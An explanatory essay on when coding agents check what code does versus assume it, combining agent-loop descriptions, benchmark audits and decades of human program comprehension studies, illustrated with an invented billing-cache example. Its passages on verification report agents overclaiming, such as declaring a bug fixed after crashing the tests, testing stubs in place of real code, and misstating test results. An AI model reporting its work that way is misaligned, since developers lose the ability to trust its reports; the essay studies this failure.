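# When Coding Agents Verify What Code Does and When They Assume It: The View from Program Comprehension Research

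## What does it mean to verify what code does, and what does it mean to assume it?

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works on software in a loop, issuing commands and edits through tools and reading the results. A developer asks the agent in ordinary language to fix a bug or add a feature, for example, and gets back a changed program. Most of that program existed before the request, and the change is right only if it fits what the existing code does. The agent therefore needs beliefs about that code. It can work them out from the program text, run the program and look at the result, or guess from names, comments and habit. A wrong guess can lead to an edit that looks sensible but fails in use.

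Here, an agent's "belief" need only mean a statement about the program that the agent asserts in its messages or that its edit depends on.

### The agent loop

The scaffold, which many developers call a "harness", is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The scaffold combines the developer's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model then either writes a final message to the developer or requests a tool call, which is one action such as reading a file, searching, editing or running a command. The scaffold carries out each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model writes a message without requesting another tool call, which the scaffold treats as the end of the work.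 OpenAI calls the whole process from request to final message a "turn", and one turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. But the basic loop does not require verification, so the model can write its closing message after opening one file or after running every test in the project.

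The loop leaves a full record of each task, called the trajectory, which contains the agent's tool calls, their outputs and its messages. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that an agent leaves a trace when it tries a command before writing code, while a human developer does not. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent opened a function before relying on it.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, including both the prompt and the response. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Later in a long task, the agent may then have only a condensed version of a file it read early on.

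### Tests, hidden tests and SWE-bench Verified

A test is a short program that runs other code and compares the result with the expected result. Software projects keep large collections of tests and run them after each change. A hidden test is one that graders run on an agent's finished work. The agent never sees the test, so it cannot tailor its edit to pass it.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a real problem report that the maintainers had already resolved. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. Graders then run two groups of hidden tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the agent fixed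 the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after, so they show whether the agent's edit broke something else. An agent solves the task only if both groups pass.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to a table R&D World (2026) published in June 2026. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting these scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests for one task imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 could reproduce the maintainers' fix for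 one task from a snippet of the task description.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail.

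These faults matter for any study of checking. Passing a sound hidden test shows that the edit worked in the cases tested, but not how the agent arrived at it. An agent that remembers the fix from training can pass without examining the code, while one that traced the code carefully can fail because of a function's name. Researchers therefore have to read the trajectory as well as the score to learn whether an agent checked its beliefs.

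### Four routes to a belief about code

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company bills customers from prepaid accounts. Its billing service already calls a function named `get_balance` to print the balance on statements. A developer asks a coding agent to make the service refuse any charge larger than the money in the account. This is the existing function:

```python
def get_balance(account):
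    """Return the account's current balance."""
    entry = cache.get(account.id)
    if entry and time.time() - entry.saved_at < 60:
        return entry.amount
    amount = ledger.read_balance(account.id)
    cache[account.id] = Entry(amount, time.time())
    return amount
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description for human readers that has no effect on what the function returns. The body, below it, first checks a cache, a store of recent answers. If the stored answer is less than 60 seconds old, the function returns it. Otherwise, it reads the ledger, which holds the true balance. A delay of a minute hardly matters for a printed statement.

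The cheapest way to form a belief about this function is to infer it from surface cues, features that suggest what code does without establishing it, such as a name or a familiar layout. The agent searches for "balance", sees `get_balance(account)` in the results, and takes it to return the money in the account at that moment. Its edit follows directly:

```python
if get_balance(account) < amount:
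    raise InsufficientFunds
```

Suppose an account holds 100 dollars. A charge of 80 arrives, the new line calls `get_balance`, the cache stores 100, and the ledger drops to 20. Twenty seconds later a charge of 50 arrives. The function returns the stored 100, so the charge goes through and the account falls to minus 30. A function's name doesn't establish what it does, because the body would run the same way under any other name. Programmers mostly choose names in good faith, so a guess based on the name is often right, but a reader can't tell from the name alone when it is wrong. The same problem occurs in real code. In one of the original SWE-bench tasks, a user noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored its `copy` argument and always behaved as if the value were `False`.

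An agent can also rely on someone else's claim about the code, such as a docstring, a page of documentation, or a report from a subagent (a second agent to which the first hands part of the work). Docstrings and documentation are surface cues, as names are, but they make explicit claims, which their writers may once have had good reason to believe. Here the docstring repeats the error in the name, and the agent makes the same faulty edit with more confidence. A subagent might report that `get_balance` reads the ledger, which is true of some calls but leaves out the cache. If it traced the body and mentions the 60 seconds, the first agent can make a sound edit. The report alone doesn't show whether the subagent traced the body. A claim by itself establishes only that someone made it, and its reliability depends on what that person or agent looked at and whether the code has changed since.

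Running the code replaces opinion with an observation. The agent creates a test account with 100 dollars, calls `get_balance` and gets 100. It concludes that the function works, and makes the faulty edit again. The observation was accurate, but it covered a single call on an account where nothing had changed, so the stored balance matched the true one. Calling the function, making a charge and immediately calling the function again would have exposed the problem. The unchanged answer would give the agent good reason not to rely on `get_balance`, though it would not explain the delay or show how long it lasts. A run shows only how the code behaves in the cases tried, at the time they are tried. Monperrus replayed old commands from one developer's agent sessions and found that, of the 109 whose replay was informative, 31 no longer gave the same answer because a tool, a data file or the code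 itself had changed.

Tracing means working out what code does by following its control flow and data flow step by step, that is, which lines run in which order and where each value comes from. An agent that traces the eight lines above learns about the cache and the 60-second limit, and writes a different edit:

```python
if ledger.read_balance(account.id) < amount:
    raise InsufficientFunds
```

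Of the four routes, only tracing covers cases that nobody has run, but it also demands the most reasoning. An agent may misread a condition or overlook a relevant line in another file. For example, if another function emptied the cache after every charge, `get_balance` would have been safe. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a recorded run had violated a security requirement in 87.99% of cases, but was right only 61.16% of the time when it judged the source code. According to the paper, this is because source code requires reasoning about many possible executions, whereas a record contains one. Both figures concern only security, and judging a recorded run answers a narrower question, since one harmless run does not show that the program is safe.

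An agent checks, or verifies, a belief about code when it does something that could show the belief to be false, such as reading the relevant function body or running the relevant case. The single call on the quiet test account did not check whether the balance is up to date, because it would have returned 100 with or without a cache. It did check other beliefs, such as that the function exists and returns a number. An unverified assumption is a belief about a program's behaviour that an agent acts on without having checked it. Such a belief may well be true. If the function had contained no cache, the first edit would have read the true balance, but the agent would still have been relying on an assumption. A check does not guarantee a true belief either, since an agent can open the right lines and misunderstand them.

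### Existing code, one's own change, and the report

People often use "verify" to mean three things: finding out what the existing code does, finding out whether one's own change works, and truthfully reporting what one has checked. An agent can do any one of these and neglect the others.

The agent may well test its faulty edit to the billing service. Agents commonly do this by replacing `get_balance` with a stub, a stand-in that returns a fixed number, here 10. The agent then attempts a charge of 50, sees the service refuse it, and records a pass. Its new line does work when the balance is correct, but the test reveals nothing about the real `get_balance`, which it never ran. This happens in practice. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every unsuccessful run and found that in 75.3% of them the agent either skipped a relevant check of the path a user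 would take or tested a helper, stub or proxy instead.

Even a test that runs the real code can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case from Django, a web framework. One of Django's classes wraps an output stream, and calling `flush()` on the wrapper, which should send waiting text out immediately, had no effect. A patch by the model Qwen3-Coder added a flush to every `write()` but did not fix `flush()` itself. The project's own test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks only whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. The writes had flushed it, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()` alone, the underlying stream was not flushed. The patch also caused an error on outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

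*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses the term "silent miss" for a submission that the agent hands in as finished but that fails hidden tests, when the agent gets no sign of the failure. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance, so having a model review the work is a weak safeguard.

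An agent can make a silent miss without saying anything false about its work. The billing agent could truthfully write that it added a guard, tested it with a stub and did not open `get_balance`. That report would be honest about the unchecked belief, and a developer could act on that information. An overclaim, by contrast, is a final report of work that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do, as when the billing agent writes that it tested the guard against the real ledger. Gao records a related failure in which an agent running the model Devstral declared a bug fixed. Its edit had crashed the test program before either of the two requested tests could start, so neither test had produced a result. In a separate experiment, Gao gave models records of test results to interpret. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts in the records and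 another 11 claimed more than the checks could support.

### Why every agent assumes something

The better edit to the billing service also rests on assumptions. It calls `ledger.read_balance`, whose name is no better evidence of what the function does than `get_balance` was. An agent that opens that function will find a database query that depends on a database driver, the database, the Python interpreter and the operating system, and nobody traces all of those to add two lines of code.

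Tracing one function exhaustively would not help either. A function with 20 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>20</sup> possible paths, more than a million, even before considering the values that flow through them. Most programs also have too many possible inputs to run them all. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents write security software and a proof tool checks it mathematically. A completed proof holds for all inputs, while a test with known answers holds only for the inputs it contains. But the proof shows that the code meets its specification, a formal statement of what the code should do, and someone still has to judge whether that specification is right. If the specification allowed balances to be up to 60 seconds old, `get_balance` would pass and customers could still overspend.

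Human programmers have the same problem. Some study a program broadly before changing it (a systematic strategy), while others look only at the parts that seem relevant (an as-needed strategy). Both people and agents have to decide which beliefs to check. It makes sense to ask whether the edit would be different if the belief were false, how likely that is, how much harm an error would do, and how much work the check would take. The answers all favour checking `get_balance`, since its eight lines take one tool call to read and a mistake costs money, but they don't favour checking what Python's `<` sign means.

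Most beliefs lie somewhere in between, and an agent often cannot tell in advance which of them matter. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature commitment" for an edit or submission made before the agent has examined the relevant evidence. They note that an edit can look right after the agent reads the target function, even though a caller it never opened would change that judgement. In the billing service, the caller might process several charges for one customer at the same time. Two 80-dollar charges could then both be checked against a correct ledger balance of 100 dollars, and both go through.

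## How much of a program do human programmers study before they change it?

Human programmers also choose between verifying what code does and assuming it, and program comprehension researchers have recorded what they do since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, researchers give a programmer unfamiliar code and a change to make, then track which parts the programmer reads. Many also ask participants to think aloud, because a list of opened files doesn't show what a participant believed about them.

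The best-known results conflict. In one experiment, programmers who traced a whole program before changing it succeeded, while those who read only selected parts failed. In another, every expert read selectively, and they generally did well. Researchers usually attribute the difference to program size. The purpose of the change, whether programmers could run the code, and how "systematic" is defined also matter.

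### The case for studying the whole program

For *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987), David Littman, Jeannine Pinto, Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway videotaped experienced programmers enhancing a personnel database program. Some worked systematically, following data through the whole program, while others worked as needed and studied little beyond the code they had to change. Only the systematic programmers made successful changes.

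The researchers' explanation was that the as-needed programmers missed interactions between parts of the program. Suppose, as an invented example, that one part of a personnel database stores employee records and another prints them, and that both are written for records with six fields. A programmer who reads only the storage code can add a seventh field there without noticing a problem. The printing code then breaks or prints fields under the wrong headings. A programmer who had followed a record from storage to printing would have known to change both parts.

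The study was small, with ten professional programmers and a 250-line Fortran program (about five printed pages), according to the table of the field's experiments in Vans's doctoral dissertation (1996). The programmers also chose their own strategies, so those who traced the data may have been better programmers to begin with, and ten people are too few to rule that out.

### What experts leave unread

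In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), Koenemann and Robertson saw nobody work systematically. They recruited 12 experts with an average of 7.6 years' programming experience and gave them a text formatter, which lays out documents for printing. Its 636 lines of Pascal consisted of a short main program and 39 procedures and functions. The code had no comments, but the researchers supplied a separate description of each procedure and charts of how the parts fitted together. Each expert had one change to make, such as adding boldface or altering the default footer. The experts asked for one piece of code or documentation at a time, so the researchers had a complete list of what each person saw.

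On average, the experts looked at a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the program's lines. Nobody looked at more than about half of the code, and one person looked at only a tenth. On average, an expert never saw even a call to or mention of another 24% of the procedures and functions. The whole experiment included only two cases of someone working intensively through the execution of a piece of code to understand it.

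The experts chose what to read based on the change they had to make. They gave most attention to the code they had to edit or could copy from. They looked at code that interacted with it only if they noticed the interaction and thought they needed to understand it. They used the charts and the main program mostly to find their way around, and procedure names as beacons, which are surface cues in code that signal a known purpose. Koenemann and Robertson followed three experts through the same task in detail, and all three began writing as soon as they reached the code that needed editing.

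A quarter of the procedures were never opened by any expert. Most of these were small utilities, such as `max`, which experts could reasonably take on trust, but some were complex and important to the program's main job. The experts generally performed well but missed some interactions with distant code. Letovsky and colleagues had found the same weakness, with more serious consequences.

The experiment's design may have discouraged reading. Participants had to request every piece and could see only one at a time, and the researchers had advised them to work efficiently. Afterwards, participants said they had worked as they normally did, but they also complained that switching between pieces was burdensome. Those who looked at fewer pieces tended to finish the modification sooner (the correlation between pieces viewed and modification time was 0.73).

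### Program size

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the conflict to size. A programmer can trace all of a 250-line program, they argue, but as programs grow the cost of doing so becomes prohibitive, and detailed study shrinks to a few relevant parts. Vans considers line-by-line study simply infeasible for systems of 50,000 lines or more. (Vans also credits Koenemann and Robertson with finding that systematic readers did better, although nobody in their experiment read systematically.)

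At that scale the argument is hard to dispute, but it explains the experiments less well. The text formatter was only about two and a half times as long as the personnel database. Corritore and Wiedenbeck, in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers* (2000), used a longer program and found that programmers read more broadly. They gave 30 professionals an airline database of about 800 lines, with half working in C and half in C++. Participants studied it for 30 minutes and made a small change, then returned about a week later to make two more. On average they opened 75% of the available files in the study period, 46% during the first of the later changes and 39% during the second.

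By the end, these programmers had opened most of the code. Corritore and Wiedenbeck conclude that looking at only one task can miss the broad understanding programmers build up over several. However, the researchers set aside half an hour for study, which a working programmer with a deadline may not do. They also counted a file as soon as someone opened it, and could not tell how much of it the person had read.

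In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas let 38 computer science students decide how much of a program to study before changing it. The program was a 3,600-line Java system for a lending library, and it came with documentation. The students had to remove every trace of ISBNs and then add e-mail addresses for borrowers. Twenty-two students tried to get an overview before editing, and 16 started on the change straight away. Among those who tried to get an overview, 73% got both changes right, compared with 50% of those who started straight away.

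Students who took an overview of the program first spent about as long on the two changes as those who did not, with medians of 112 and 107 minutes. They were slower on the first change, with a median of 53 minutes against 39, but faster on the second, at 59 minutes against 70. Karahasanović and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about time, because the pattern varied with how they had asked students to report their thoughts. Most of the students took the overview even though the program was almost six times as long as the text formatter.

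### The purpose of the change

The same person may read broadly for one job and narrowly for another. Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy* (1998), followed one software engineer through his first two years at a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks, asked what he had been doing, watched him work for half an hour and usually had him draw a map of the system as he then understood it.

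When fixing bugs, the engineer tried to understand only the code behind the current problem. He relied mainly on reading that code and running simulations in the laboratory, and he tended to forget what he had learned once he moved on. When adding a feature, he spent much longer studying how the whole system fitted together, because the new feature had to work with all the existing ones. He read documentation and consulted colleagues as well as reading the source code, and he wrote his own specifications. Singer and Lethbridge consider neither approach better in general, since each serves a different goal.

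One engineer's case cannot show how common this is, but it counts against the idea that some programmers are systematic by temperament and others are not. Other studies show smaller effects of the same kind. In Koenemann and Robertson's experiment, the three people who changed a default value looked at an average of 15.5% of the program's code listings, while the three who had one of the other tasks looked at 26.4%. In a study by Karahasanović and colleagues, several students said they had skipped the overview because the first task was a deletion and their programming tool could list every place where "ISBN" occurred.

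How much programmers study also depends on what they think their employer wants. One of Koenemann and Robertson's experts began with the general description of the program because he assumed that "my employer wants me to do it right and not fast". He said that for a fast job he would have asked for a chart, guessed where the program handled headers and footers, and gone straight to that code.

However, a difference in purpose cannot explain the conflicting results of the two early experiments. Participants in both had to change what a program did, and in Koenemann and Robertson's experiment, even the experts who were adding a new feature read selectively.

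### The chance to run the code

Koenemann and Robertson's experts worked without running any code. The researchers thought, but did not check, that most of the interactions the experts missed "would have become immediately evident" if the experts had been able to test their changes. If so, selective reading is less risky in ordinary work, where programmers can read a little, make the edit, and use a failed run to find what they missed.

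Later studies that let programmers run the code suggest that running it helps less than expected. Karahasanović and colleagues' students could run the library system and had examples of correct results to compare with, but 14 of the 38 failed to deliver both changes correctly. A common mistake was to cut too much or too little from the statement that handled book searches, so that the application did not work properly. Running the application could expose the mistake only if the student tried the right search.

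In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, 2004), five developers each made the same change to jEdit, a text editor with 64,994 lines of Java. The editor automatically saves backup copies of open files, and the developers had to add a check box to turn this off. They had one hour to investigate, during which they could run jEdit but not edit its code, and then two hours to make the change. At any point, they could try eight test cases, written as steps to carry out in the editor.

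Two developers produced very good solutions in little more than half the time allowed. One produced a workable but poor solution, and two had nothing that worked when time ran out. Those two could see from the tests that their changes were failing, but they didn't know that part of the edit belonged in a method called `propertiesChanged`, which runs whenever a user alters the settings. In Java, a method is a function that belongs to a larger unit called a class. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but the programmer still has to find the code responsible.

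Tools that analyse code without running it can narrow the search. One of Karahasanović and colleagues' students deleted the line that defined the ISBN field and used the resulting compiler errors to find code that depended on it. The student found most of the relevant code without studying the program's design. The method worked because the program would not compile while code still referred to the deleted field. It would not have worked for `get_balance`, the billing function that can return a balance up to a minute old, because code that relies on an outdated balance still compiles.

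### What researchers mean by "systematic"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Researchers have applied it to quite different amounts of reading, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | Lines of code | What would count as broad or systematic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letovsky and colleagues | 10 professionals | 250 | Tracing data flow through the program |
| Koenemann and Robertson | 12 experts | 636 | Detailed study of the whole program before editing |
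| Corritore and Wiedenbeck | 30 professionals | 783 (C) or 822 (C++) | Opening all or almost all of the files |
| Karahasanović and colleagues | 38 students | 3,600 | Getting an overview before editing |
| Robillard and colleagues | 5 students or recent graduates | 64,994 | Reading all the source code line by line |

Karahasanović and colleagues used the loosest definition of a systematic approach. Their Norwegian students could meet it by reading the documentation, reading some code or running the application before making changes. In the activity logs, the researchers looked for students who spent more than 60 seconds per visit on most of the classes they opened early in the first task. Koenemann and Robertson's three experts who had the same task all read general descriptions of the text formatter before searching for the code to edit. They would arguably count as systematic under Karahasanović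 and colleagues' definition, although Koenemann and Robertson classed them as working as needed.

The results are more consistent once the definitions are separated. Getting an overview before editing seems to help and may take little time. One small experiment on a very short program supports tracing the entire program, but none of the later studies tested this on a long one.

The evidence that taking an overview helps is modest. Sixteen of the 22 students who took one got both tasks right, against eight of the 16 who did not. By Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small groups, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the strategy made no difference. The students also chose their own approach, as the programmers in the 1986 study had done. Karahasanović and colleagues found no significant difference in background between the groups, but the groups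 may still have differed in care or motivation. In the first task, however, eight of the students who took an overview failed to remove all the affected variables and methods, compared with two of the others, and the researchers could not explain this result.

Evidence from large programs is even scarcer. Von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed the field in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (1995) and found only one experiment on code of more than 40,000 lines. Later studies of programs that size have had few participants, because each participant requires hours of recording and analysis. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, for example, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues observed 13 developers, only three of them experts, for three hours each on a 54,000-line program.

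### How a selective reader decides what to read

Everyone reads a large program selectively, so the difference between good and bad work has to come from which parts people read and how they use what they read. Robillard and colleagues designed their experiment to find this difference. All five developers spent an hour investigating before they could edit anything, so the two who failed did not fail because they started editing too early.

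The successful developers looked at more methods during that hour than the unsuccessful ones. They mostly found these methods through keyword searches and cross-references, which list the places where a program uses a given function or variable. They then wrote plans that named the methods they intended to change, and followed those plans almost exactly. The unsuccessful developers relied more on scrolling through files and picking methods from a list. They kept returning to the same few methods, and put nearly all of their new code in one place although the design called for changes in several places.

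While scrolling through a file, one of the unsuccessful developers paused with `propertiesChanged` on the screen and the word "Autosave" visible in it, then moved on without any sign of having noticed the method. The three developers who produced a working change had all reached the method through a cross-reference, so they already had a reason to think it mattered. Robillard and colleagues compare the oversight to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. They suggest that programmers find relevant code only when they are searching for it.

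Robillard and colleagues call the successful approach "methodical" rather than systematic, because nobody read the whole of jEdit. In the 1986 study's terms, a methodical developer still works as needed but chooses more carefully what to study. Searching broadly did not guarantee a good solution. The developer whose solution was workable but poor had searched in much the same way as the two best, but had planned to change three methods and ended up changing seven. Experience may also have mattered, since the two who failed were the least experienced of the five. Because they studied so few people, Robillard and colleagues offer these patterns as hypotheses.

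The integrated model of von Mayrhauser and Vans describes how such a search proceeds from moment to moment. It combines two older accounts of how people understand code. In top-down comprehension, a programmer starts with an expectation, such as "this program must sort the records somewhere", and looks for code that fits it. In bottom-up comprehension, the programmer reads individual statements and groups them into larger units. This produces one mental picture of the order in which statements run and another of what they represent in the real world. The statement `pcboards = pcboards - sold` is a subtraction in the first picture and a fall in the stock of circuit boards in the second.

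According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, programmers switch between these modes throughout a task, drawing on what they already know. Someone reading line by line may recognise a sorting pattern, conclude that the code sorts something, and look for evidence of that. If they then reach code they can't make sense of, they go back to reading line by line. The model is based largely on observations of professionals maintaining real software, in some cases systems of 80,000 lines or more. It describes the switching well but doesn't predict when a particular person will switch.

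Koenemann and Robertson's recordings suggest one such rule. Their experts read bottom-up mainly in the code they had to edit, and elsewhere only when they had no expectation or when an expectation failed. This saves a great deal of effort when expectations are right, but when an expectation is wrong and nothing in view contradicts it, nothing prompts the programmer to trace the code. For example, a programmer who expects `get_balance` to return the current balance, and sees it called in a sensible place, has no reason to trace it.

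### What to expect from any reader who cannot read everything

These studies observed people, most of them working on small programs, but some of the constraints they found would apply to any reader with more code than it can study. A coding agent could read all 636 lines of the text formatter in a few tool calls, so it could study larger programs in full than a person could, but many real systems are far too large even for an agent to study in full.

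We should expect such a reader to study the code near the edit closely and the rest only lightly or not at all. Its mistakes should then cluster where the edited code interacts with code it never opened. The most dangerous cases are those in which nothing in the code it read mentions the other part, because then it has no reason to look further. It is more informative to ask which parts of the program the edit could affect, and whether the reader examined them, than to count the files it opened, because the count alone will not reveal these gaps.

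Running the code should catch some of these mistakes, provided the runs exercise the interaction in question. Koenemann and Robertson's optimism about testing is compatible with the failures in the jEdit experiment, because a programmer who sees a test fail may still not know where to look for the cause. A reader that runs code often but investigates poorly should therefore discover many of its own errors but have trouble fixing them.

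How much gets read should also depend on the instructions. A request to fix one bug is likely to lead to narrow reading, and a request for a feature that must work with many others to a wider search. The human studies give no reason to expect that readers always judge correctly how much they need to read. In the ISBN task, which looked like a simple search for a word, 38% of the students who started editing straight away got it wrong, compared with 18% of those who looked around first.

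Finally, familiarity with a program should make narrow reading less dangerous, but only if the reader remembers what it learned. Corritore and Wiedenbeck's programmers could read less in each later task partly because they had already seen most of the program. Singer and Lethbridge's engineer lost much of what he learned from one bug fix to the next. Like the 12 experts, who worked on the text formatter only once, a reader that starts every task with no memory of the last would have to find each distant interaction from scratch.

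## Which cues do programmers trust instead of tracing, and when do the cues mislead them?

Programmers who read selectively still form beliefs about the code they skip. For example, the experts who modified the text formatter judged many procedures by their names. Researchers in the 1980s worked out how programmers infer what code does from cues like these, and later experiments with unusual or badly named code showed where those inferences go wrong.

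### Hypotheses and beacons

Ruven Brooks published an account of the process in 1983, and *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (Tiemens, 1989) sets it out step by step. A programmer makes a first guess about the whole program as soon as they learn anything about its purpose, and the program's name is usually enough. If the guess is "this program produces invoices", the programmer's knowledge of invoicing and programming leads to narrower guesses, perhaps that the program adds up the charges on each account and sorts the invoices by date. The programmer follows one guess at a time, narrowing it until it concerns something that would be visible in the code.

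At that point the programmer scans the code for beacons. A typical beacon for sorting is a pair of loops containing code that compares two values and swaps them. A programmer who finds one concludes that the program sorts, treats those lines as explained, and moves on to another guess. Some beacons are weaker than others. For example, code that swaps two values might belong to a sort or to an undo command. Programmers also notice strong beacons unrelated to the current guess, and these influence their later guesses.

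When a guess matches no code, or some lines remain unexplained, the programmer goes back to the code and either changes the guess or reinterprets the lines. Tiemens expects reinterpretation to be more common, because people rarely think of many different explanations for the same behaviour. Someone who knows that a program prints its numbers in ascending order will probably still believe that it sorts them after failing to find any sorting code, although the input might already have been in order.

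Scanning for a beacon is therefore a weak check. It could show that the expected code is missing, but finding a swap inside two loops doesn't show that the sort handles every element. Fickas and Brooks (1979), in *Recognition in a Program Understanding System*, had earlier proposed much the same procedure for software that would recognise programs automatically, with extra mechanisms for when working down from a guess failed.

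In a 1986 experiment that Tiemens describes, Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers pay special attention to beacons. Participants studied a program briefly and then recalled as much of it as they could. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines. Novices recalled 13% and 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Novices tended to remember the program from the top, and many of the beacon lines were deep inside it. Recall is indirect evidence, because a person can remember a line without having used it to understand the program.

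The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension research summarises Wiedenbeck's 1991 experiments, one of which used a false beacon. In that experiment, novice and advanced programmers studied code with or without the false beacon, described what the code did, rated their confidence and then recalled the code. False beacons tended to mislead programmers about the code's function. Genuine beacons reduced the study and mental simulation they needed, and advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. The appendix doesn't give the size of these effects.

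### Familiar plans in unfamiliar code

A beacon is useful only to someone who knows what structure it usually belongs to. Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, call these familiar structures "programming plans". One plan sums a list by starting a total at zero and adding each number in turn. Soloway and Ehrlich argue that experts also know "rules of discourse", the conventions for combining plans into programs. One convention is that a variable's name reflects its purpose.

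Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, tested what happens when a program departs from the usual plan. They wrote two Pascal programs that calculate the same average. Both read numbers until they reach 99999, which is a signal to stop and must not affect the result. The conventional program starts its total at zero and uses an `if` statement to keep 99999 out. The unconventional one adds 99999 like any other number, but starts the total at minus 99999 so that the two cancel out. In Python it would look roughly like this:

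```python
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    number = read_number()
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
```

Participants had to fill in the blank without being told what the program was for. All of them were near the end of at least their second semester of programming. In the conventional program the answer is 0, and 37 of 47 people got it right. In the unconventional program it is −1, because the loop counts the 99999 as well, and only 3 of 44 got it right. (One sentence in the paper gives the advantage to the unconventional program, but the table and the statistical test agree on these figures.)

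The odd starting value was directly above the blank, so everyone had a sign that this program was unusual. The 41 people who got it wrong spent an average of 2.42 minutes on it, about as long as others needed to complete the conventional program correctly (2.26 minutes). The three who got it right took 3.98 minutes. Most people seem to have read the unconventional program as if it were the conventional one. By standard measures of complexity, the unconventional program should have been easier, since it is shorter and has less nesting.

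### One purpose, several places

Even an ordinary plan can mislead a reader who sees only part of it. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) call a plan "delocalized" when its lines are scattered through a program. They videotaped six professional programmers adding a command to a Fortran personnel database of about 300 lines. The command had to restore records the user had deleted earlier in the same session. The programmers had documentation for every routine, and some called it better than average. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

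One programmer was writing the new command by adapting the delete routine, and found the line `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1`. The documentation correctly described `NCHNGE` as the number of changes made to the database during the session. The programmer said, "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," and copied the line. But the main program used this number to decide whether to save the database at the end. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the number should have gone down. With the copied line, the program would sometimes save a database that had not changed.

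The documentation gave the variable's role (what it held) but not its goal (what the number was for). Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both. They believe this would have prevented the error, although they had not yet tested it.

Another line, `IREC = 0`, came at the end of the delete routine. According to the documentation, `IREC` held the position of the current record, or 0 if there was no such record. The line switched off a shortcut in another routine, which would otherwise have reused the old position if the next command concerned the same person. One experienced programmer immediately concluded that the zero marked the record as gone, and this programmer's version then searched the database unnecessarily whenever someone restored a record straight after deleting it. A less experienced colleague was baffled by the same line, followed the value forward through the program, and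 found the shortcut.

None of these mistakes did much damage. Letovsky and Soloway chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but they show that a true description can lead to a false belief. The programmers also assumed that every line had a purpose. None of those who studied the program in detail noticed that one line, which restored a saved value of `IREC`, had no effect.

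### Misleading names

Names are the cue programmers see most often, and good ones help. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found faults in short pieces of code about 14% faster when the names were longer and more descriptive.

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain methods from popular Java libraries. One group saw each method with its original variable names. The other started with single letters in their place, then received the real names in two stages. Neither group saw the method's own name. The original variable names clearly saved time for three of the six methods. For example, developers who had them from the start took 2 to 7 minutes to understand `indexOfAny`, while those who began with letters took 12.5 to 22.

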